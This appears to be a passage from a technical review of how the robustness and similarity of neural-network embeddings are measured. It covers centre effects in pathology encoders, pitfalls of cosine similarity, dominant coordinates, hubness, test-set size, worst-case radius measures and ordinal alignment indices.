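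They also examined Phikon-v2 on Camelyon slides from five hospitals that they hadn't used in retraining. They grouped the embeddings automatically and scored how well the groups matched known labels, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Before retraining, the groups matched the hospital at 0.46 and the presence of a tumour at 0.00. After retraining, the scores were 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for tumour.

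### Effects on other tasks

An encoder could become invariant to stains by discarding all colour, including colour that helps with diagnosis. Both studies therefore measured performance on many other tasks, and most results improved slightly.

Filiot and colleagues report that overall performance rose by 43%, but this figure appears to describe ranks. They ranked the ten original and ten retrained encoders together on three benchmarks and added up each encoder's ranks. This sum fell by an average of 43% with retraining. The scores changed much less. On 63 tasks that classify whole slides or predict survival, the average rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. For gene activity predicted from images, the mean correlation with the measured values rose from 0.398 to 0.411.

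They also say they saw no trade-off between robustness and performance. That is true of the combined ranking, in which every encoder improved, but H0-mini did slightly worse on a set of patch-level tasks, and GenBio-PathFM did slightly worse at predicting gene activity.

With SPECTRA, average scores for gene activity and for whole-slide classification rose for all seven encoders. Calibration, which measures how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right, got worse for four of them. A hospital that sends cases for review if their predicted risk is above, for example, 20% needs good calibration as well as a classifier that ranks patients well.

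The clearest loss was on a classification task made from TCGA slides. Scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. Each site code in TCGA denotes one institution's slides of one cancer type, so traces of where a slide came from can help identify the cancer. The original encoders may have benefited from this shortcut, in which case the lower scores are a better measure of how well the embeddings capture the tissue itself. But SPECTRA may also have removed useful information about the tissue, and its developers say their experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. Testing both versions on the same cancers from hospitals outside TCGA would help. If the original encoders lost their advantage there, that advantage probably came from the shortcut.

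### When the hospital carries real information

Whether information about the centre is spurious depends on why the centres differ. De Jong and colleagues note that hospitals also treat different patients. For example, a specialist cancer hospital may receive more advanced tumours than a local one. Its slides would then differ even if both hospitals used the same stain and scanner, and an encoder should represent that difference.

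The index can't separate these two sources. Suppose a breast tumour and a colon tumour from the specialist hospital are close together because both are advanced and contain a lot of dead tissue. The index counts this as an error caused by the centre, since the patches share a centre and differ in cancer type. Including equal numbers of patches from every combination of class and centre, as PathoROB's datasets do, doesn't fix this, because unlabelled properties can still differ between centres.

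The margin also depends on the choice of labels. Grisi and colleagues tested four whole-slide encoders on prostate biopsies from two centres. When the classes were benign and cancer, the median margins ranged from −0.41 to 0.26. With six grades instead, all four medians were negative, from −0.47 to −0.09. Slides of adjacent grades can look very similar, so placing a grade 2 tumour near a grade 3 tumour from the same hospital isn't a clear mistake. The two tests also used different sets of slides, which may explain part of the drop.

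Even so, there is good evidence that much of the centre effect is technical. When an encoder fails to match the same slice across two scanners, differences between patients can't be the reason. In the Camelyon slides that Filiot and colleagues examined, three of the five hospitals used the same model of scanner. Their slides formed a single cloud in Phikon-v2's embedding space, while the two hospitals with other scanners each formed their own. If patients were the main cause, the three hospitals would have been less likely to overlap so closely.

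De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly remove the centre's signal from finished embeddings, because the directions that encode it probably overlap with those that encode biology. Training on matched tissue avoids some of this problem, since the patients are the same under every condition. If a program should account for a hospital seeing more advanced cases, developers can supply that information as a separate input. Relying on the stain for it would be risky, because the stain could change if the laboratory bought a different product.

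### Results at unseen hospitals

Developers care about the index mostly because they want to know how an encoder will perform at hospitals that supplied no training data. Grisi and colleagues tested this with linear probes. They kept the training set the same size but gradually tied class more closely to centre, until each centre supplied only certain classes. They measured how much of each probe's above-chance accuracy was lost. For example, chance accuracy with two classes is 0.5, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.79 is a loss of about 35%.

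Encoders with higher margins lost less. The table gives the Spearman correlations across the 20 encoders.

| Dataset | Margin, centres in training | Margin, unseen centres | Revised index, unseen centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| TCGA | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Tolkach-ESCA | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

So both measures help identify in advance which encoders will make a classifier more likely to learn which centre an image came from. They predict this less well at unseen centres, where the new equipment and patients also affect the results, and the margin is no better than the index there.

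These correlations concern how much accuracy an encoder lost as the shortcut got stronger, so an encoder that lost very little could still have been mediocre from the start. Ranking encoders by margin also doesn't exactly match ranking them by how well their performance held up. Among the four whole-slide encoders, PRISM had a much higher median margin than MOOZY, but MOOZY's performance held up slightly better at the training centres and clearly better at an unseen one.

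Encoder B from the earlier example of violins and flutes shows that an encoder with a bad index can still classify patches from a new hospital correctly. Here its first number stands for tumour (1) or normal tissue (−1), and its second for the stain at the first hospital (5) or the second (−5). The distances are still 2 and 10, so every patch has a margin of −0.67, which is worse than the median for any encoder in Grisi and colleagues' study. If a tumour patch from a third hospital lands at (1, 15), the nearest labelled tumour patch is 10 away and the nearest normal patch is 10.2 away, so a nearest-neighbour classifier still labels it correctly, though only just.

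If the first hospital had supplied only tumours and the second only normal tissue, a classifier that learned to classify by stain would label all tissue from the third hospital as tumour. The harm from a low index therefore depends on how diagnosis and hospital are related in the training data, and on whether the classifier relies on distances.

Other studies are consistent with these results but add only modest evidence. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, tested eight encoders on 621 slides of six types of skin tumour, from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. They measured how tightly the slides clustered by hospital, and this measure correlated strongly with the first robustness index (0.89 in absolute value). Encoders with tighter hospital clusters tended to classify tumours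 less accurately. The clustering accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy with a similarity-based classifier, and 35% with one that learned which patches to attend to.

With only eight encoders, neither figure would pass the usual test of statistical significance. Meseguer and colleagues also used slides from both hospitals for training and testing, so their results don't show how the encoders would perform at a third hospital. PLIP, which was trained on images and text posted on Twitter, had the tightest clusters and the lowest accuracy. Its low accuracy may be due to the quality of its training data rather than its separation of the hospitals.

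*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) also finds that whole-slide classifiers get worse as the label becomes more closely tied to the centre in the training data. The method of combining patches matters here too, and one that learns which patches to attend to generally kept more of its accuracy. So two developers could start from the same encoder, with the same index, and get different results at a new hospital. Grisi and colleagues therefore recommend using their margin to spot risky encoders before anyone trains a classifier, but say it doesn't replace testing on slides from other hospitals.

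## How the choice of distance and neighbours can distort the result

Some pathology encoders looked more or less robust depending on how many neighbours the tester counted. In every test described so far, the tester has to pick a distance formula, a set of items to compare against, and a way to reduce thousands of distances to one score. Any of these choices can change the result for the same encoder.

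### Cosine similarity and arbitrary scales

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) that cosine similarity can be arbitrary even when a model predicts well. They study simple linear models of the kind used to recommend films. These models give each user and each film a vector, and predict the user's interest in a film by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results (the dot product).

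Suppose a user has the vector (3, 1), and films P, Q and R have the vectors in the first row below. The predicted scores are 4, 2 and −2. If we multiply every film's first coordinate by 10 and divide every user's by 10, the user's vector becomes (0.3, 1), but the three scores stay the same. The same is true if we rescale the second coordinate instead.

| Change to the film vectors | P | Q | R | Cosine of P and Q | Cosine of P and R |
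|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| First coordinate × 10 | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | (−10, 1) | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| Second coordinate × 10 | (1, 10) | (1, −10) | (−1, 10) | −0.98 | 0.98 |

P's nearest neighbour is Q in the second row and R in the third, and no amount of viewing data could show which is right.

The penalty used against overfitting determines whether training leaves this freedom to rescale. If the penalty applies only to the product of the learned matrices, which rescaling doesn't affect, every rescaling is an equally good solution. In one version of the model, one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of 0. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether it gives the best similarities. In their simulation of 20,000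 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, three reasonable rescalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between items.

The proof covers only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar problems. Linear probes also allow coordinates to be rescaled. In the earlier example with violins and flutes, encoder B is encoder A with its second coordinate multiplied by 50, and a probe can cancel this by dividing its weight on that coordinate by 50.

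One remedy is to use cosine similarity during training as well. In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) argues that the problem disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1, as SimCLR and CLIP do, because rescaling a coordinate would change the vectors' lengths. Dividing by length only after training doesn't help, since the cosine similarities in the table already include that step.

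The same three films show a gap in Bouhsine's proof. When scaled to length 1, their coordinates are all 0.71 or −0.71. Changing 0.71 to 0.8 in the first coordinate and to 0.6 in the second, while keeping the signs, leaves all the lengths at 1 but raises the cosine of P and Q from 0 to 0.28. With a large and varied set of items, the length-1 rule should normally determine the scale of each coordinate. The similarities are then well defined, but they may still not match human judgment. CLIP follows the rule, yet it gives some mirrored layouts a similarity above 0.99.

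### A few coordinates can decide the distance

In some language models, one coordinate is so large that it almost determines the distance by itself. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, which represent each word in context with 768 numbers. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, $u_iv_i/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, so the paper averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of words or word pieces. In two of XLNet's late layers, a single coordinate accounted for at least 99% of the average similarity.

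That could be harmless, because a coordinate with the same large value for every word would push all similarities towards 1 and leave their order mostly intact. To check, they removed the coordinates that contributed most and recomputed the similarities. The table shows the share of variation in the original similarities that the new ones explain, for the last layer of each model and for GloVe, an older set of word vectors.

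| Model | One coordinate removed (%) | Three removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 98.7 | 95.4 |
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 23.2 |
| RoBERTa | 56.6 | 30.1 |
| BERT | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| XLNet | 2.8 | 2.4 |

In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate out of 768 almost entirely determined which words counted as similar, though the model hardly used it. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant coordinates to zero in XLNet and GPT-2, the predicted words barely changed. In BERT, the mismatch between these coordinates' effect on similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller. Many of the dominant coordinates responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in the text.

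The best remedy was to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities then agreed better with people's ratings of word pairs in nearly every layer, except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the average alone wasn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also vary enormously. After standardizing, the last layers matched people's ratings about as well as the middle layers or better. Much of the apparent loss of information about word meaning that earlier studies had found in the last layers therefore came from the choice of distance.

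However, standardizing changes what the test measures. If a search program uses raw cosine similarity, only a test of raw similarities predicts what it will return. The standardized score helps show whether a better distance could extract more information from the same embeddings. These four models were trained to predict words, so the result may not hold for encoders trained to produce good cosine similarities.

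### Easy features take up more of the distance

A network can compute two features equally well even though one influences its distances far more than the other. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to compute both perfectly on new lists.

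They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%.

If a feature with two equally common values explains a share $s$ of the total variance $V$, switching it moves the average embedding by $2\sqrt{sV}$. With $V=1$, these shares give a distance of 1.41 for the easy feature and 0.45 for the hard one. Two random inputs are typically about 1.41 apart, so switching the hard feature looks like a minor change even though it reverses one of the network's two answers.

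Easy features take up more variance than hard ones partly because networks learn them first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Common features also took up more variance than rare ones of the same difficulty. The bias towards easy features reversed in one experiment, where shape took up more variance than colour in image networks with skip connections, although colour was easier to learn.

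Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the weak signal affected the network's answers. By shifting the hidden vectors along the direction for one feature, they could reverse the network's answer about that feature on every list without affecting the other answer. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller shift than reversing the other.

This limits what a distance test can show about a network. Later layers may depend on a feature that barely moves the embedding, as with left and right in CLIP. A large movement also doesn't prove that later layers use the feature, as XLNet's dominant coordinate shows.

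The same caution applies to comparing whole networks by the distances between their embeddings. In these experiments, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard one. The results were much the same with cosine distance instead of Euclidean.

Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve the problem. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, at most two directions in the small network's last hidden layer can affect its two outputs, so irrelevant directions would dominate the distance. To find out which features a network uses, a tester has to change a feature and check whether the output changes, and even this only covers features the tester already suspects.

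The imbalance can also affect classifiers later trained on the embeddings. When both features were equally strong predictors of a new label, these classifiers relied more on the easy one. If the easy feature is spurious, a classifier may still rely on it even if the network can compute the right one.

### Hubs, the neighbours of everything

In spaces with many dimensions, a few points can become the nearest neighbours of a large share of the others. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software package for measuring and reducing this effect, uses "hubs" for these points and "antihubs" for points that are not among the nearest neighbours of any other point. It lists odd music recommendations among the consequences.

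The $k$-occurrence of a point is the number of other points that have it among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average is always $k$, because each point has exactly $k$ nearest neighbours, so if a hub appears in more neighbour lists, other points must appear in fewer.

A calculation shows how hubs can arise when each coordinate of the points follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and one extra point lies at the exact centre. In two dimensions, a typical point is 1.4 from the centre, and about 35% of the other points are closer to it than that. In 100 dimensions, a typical point is 10 from the centre and about 14 from any other point. Most of those distances to other points lie between 12.4 and 15.9, and fewer than one point in 100,000 is closer than the centre. In a collection of 1,000, the central point would therefore be the nearest neighbour of almost every other point.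 Real collections rarely have a point exactly at the centre, but the same effect occurs in a weaker form for points somewhat nearer to it than average.

Researchers often measure hubness by the skewness of the $k$-occurrences, which is 0 if they are spread symmetrically and high if a few points have very large counts. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that skewness for normally distributed data rose from −0.10 to 2.32 and then 11.62 as the number of dimensions increased. With all vectors scaled to length 1, and therefore at the same distance from the centre, it was only 0.05, 0.27 and 0.37.

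Scaling may help less with real embeddings, which don't spread evenly in all directions. But hubness seems to depend on the number of directions in which the data really vary, and this can be much smaller than the length of the vector. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) credits this explanation to Radovanović and colleagues, whose 2010 work is the usual reference on hubness. In *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), which compares word embeddings for descriptions of piano performances, several models had marked hubness, and almost all did better after a correction for it.

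Hubs can distort the within-space test because a single original may be the nearest to hundreds of changed clips. If 300 of 1,000 changed clips fail, and the same three originals are nearest in 200 of those cases, the score of 0.7 reflects those three recordings more than how the encoder handles the change. Logging which original was nearest to each changed clip, and repeating the test without the worst hubs, would reveal this with almost no extra work.

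### Larger test sets give lower scores

A nearest-neighbour test also gets harder as the collection grows, even without hubs. Suppose each unrelated original has a chance $q$ of being closer to a changed clip than the clip's own original. If these chances are independent, the expected pass rate with $n$ originals is

$$(1-q)^{n-1}$$

The first column of results below uses $q=0.001$ for every clip. In the second column, half the clips have $q=0$ and the other half have $q=0.002$, so the average $q$ is the same.

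| Number of originals | Same chance for every clip (%) | Half never fail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| 1,001 | 36.8 | 56.8 |
| 10,001 | 0.005 | 50.0 |

With 101 originals the two encoders score almost the same, but with 10,001 one fails every time and the other passes half the time. A score at one size therefore doesn't predict the score at another, so a developer should test at roughly the size of the collection that people will search.

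The formula also changes the interpretation of the lowest score in the 2019 study, the reconstruction network's 17% pass rate against 999 other originals. If every clip had the same chance of failing, $q$ would be about 0.0018, so a changed clip would be closer to its own original than to about 99.8% of the others. The chances surely varied, so the true average of this percentage is probably lower, perhaps much lower. Reporting it next to the pass rate would help because, unlike the pass rate, it doesn't systematically fall as the collection grows.

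### Averages that hide the worst cases

The average distance that embeddings move can hide rare failures. If one encoder moves the embeddings of 100 changed images by 0.1 each, and another moves 95 of them by 0.05 and five by 1.05, both have an average of 0.1, but only the second is likely to place a changed image closer to a different image than to its original.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, propose a measure of the worst case called DivergenceRadius. For one image and one kind of edit, such as JPEG compression, they embed the image at several settings of the edit. They then find the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings and report its radius:

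$$r=\min_{c}\max_{k}\left\|E(T_k(x))-c\right\|$$

Here $T_k$ is the edit at setting $k$, and $c$ is the centre of the ball. All embeddings have length 1, so the radius is between 0 and 1. Adding settings can never make the radius smaller, whereas adding many mild ones lowers an average.

Liu and colleagues object to a simpler measure, the largest angle between any two of the embeddings, because it understates how scattered they can be. For example, three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle are 120 degrees apart, which gives 0.75 on Liu and colleagues' scaled cosine distance, while the radius is 1.

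The tests covered six networks from the CLIP and DINOv2 families and nine kinds of edit. Neither family was better under every edit. On ImageNet photographs, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for a DINOv2 network and 0.084 for a CLIP network of the same size and design. Under defocus blur, the order reversed: 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Larger CLIP networks were mostly less stable than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 network was more stable.

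Liu and colleagues conclude that the networks generally lack robustness, but this doesn't follow from the radii alone. Two points in a ball of radius $r$ are at most $2r$ apart, so if an image has a radius of 0.084, all its versions have cosine similarities of at least 0.986 with each other. Whether that is close enough depends on how near other images are, which neither the radius nor the invariance scores in synesis take into account. Dividing the radius by the distance to the nearest other image would make encoders easier to compare.

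The link to accuracy is better evidence. Images with larger radii were less likely to keep their correct label, and the relationship was roughly linear. But ranking edits by radius doesn't exactly predict how much they reduce accuracy. Blur that imitates frosted glass cut a CLIP classifier's accuracy from 68.4% to 59.0%, while defocus blur, which had a larger radius, cut it to 60.1%.

DivergenceRadius also solves only half of the original problem. It takes the worst setting for each image, but Liu and colleagues then average over images, so five very unstable images in a hundred could still go unnoticed. It would help to report the worst tenth of images as well, as Grisi and colleagues did for tissue patches. The radius also doesn't show which setting caused the movement, so an encoder that fails only under extreme compression can have the same radius as one that fails under mild compression.

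### Outliers and a measure based on order

When a tester compares two whole spaces, a few extreme points can dominate the score. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, avoid this by using only the order of distances. Their triplet similarity index (TSI) is the share of triplets on which both spaces agree about which of two points is closer to a third. Take three points with these distances:

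| | A to B | A to C | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First space | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Second space | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

A is closer to B than to C in the first space, but closer to C in the second. B and C are each closer to A than to each other in both spaces. The spaces therefore agree on two of the three comparisons, so the index is 2/3. Two unrelated spaces score about 0.5 if there are few ties, whatever the number of points or dimensions. Some popular measures lack this fixed baseline. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all points in two spaces, gave some unrelated random spaces an almost perfect score.

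To test the effect of outliers, Soares and colleagues took 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions, moved 2% of them by increasing amounts, and compared the result with the original. The other 980 points hadn't moved, so a sensible score should stay high. The TSI can't fall below the share of triplets that contain no moved point, which is

$$\frac{980\times 979\times 978}{1000\times 999\times 998}\approx 0.94$$

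It stayed close to that limit, while CKA fell almost to 0. So did a measure that counts how many of the same nearest neighbours each point has in both spaces. The same happened with embeddings from a trained image network.

Soares and colleagues trace the collapse of the neighbour count to using dot products to find neighbours, so the collapse is weak evidence against counting neighbours in general. For a query at (1, 1), the dot product is 2.1 with a point at (1.1, 1) and 50 with an outlier at (50, 0), so the outlier counts as nearer and becomes a hub. By Euclidean distance, the first point is 0.1 away and the outlier about 49. The TSI used Euclidean distance in this test, and a neighbour count based on the same distance should have lost only a few percent.

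Counting shared neighbours is useful because it measures what a search returns. *Similarity of nearest-neighbor query results in deep latent spaces* (Tovstogan, Serra and Bogdanov, 2022) compares neighbour queries across music embedding spaces. The count needs a baseline because even unrelated spaces share some neighbours by chance. In a collection of 1,000 clips, two such spaces share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours and about 10% of their hundred nearest.

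The TSI can be close to 1 even if a search gives poor results, because most triplets compare points that are far from the query. Suppose a second space puts each point's ten nearest neighbours in random order but is otherwise the same. Only 45 of the 498,501 comparisons from each point compare two of those ten, and about half of those 45 would change. The index would stay above 0.9999, but the nearest neighbour would be wrong nine times out of ten.
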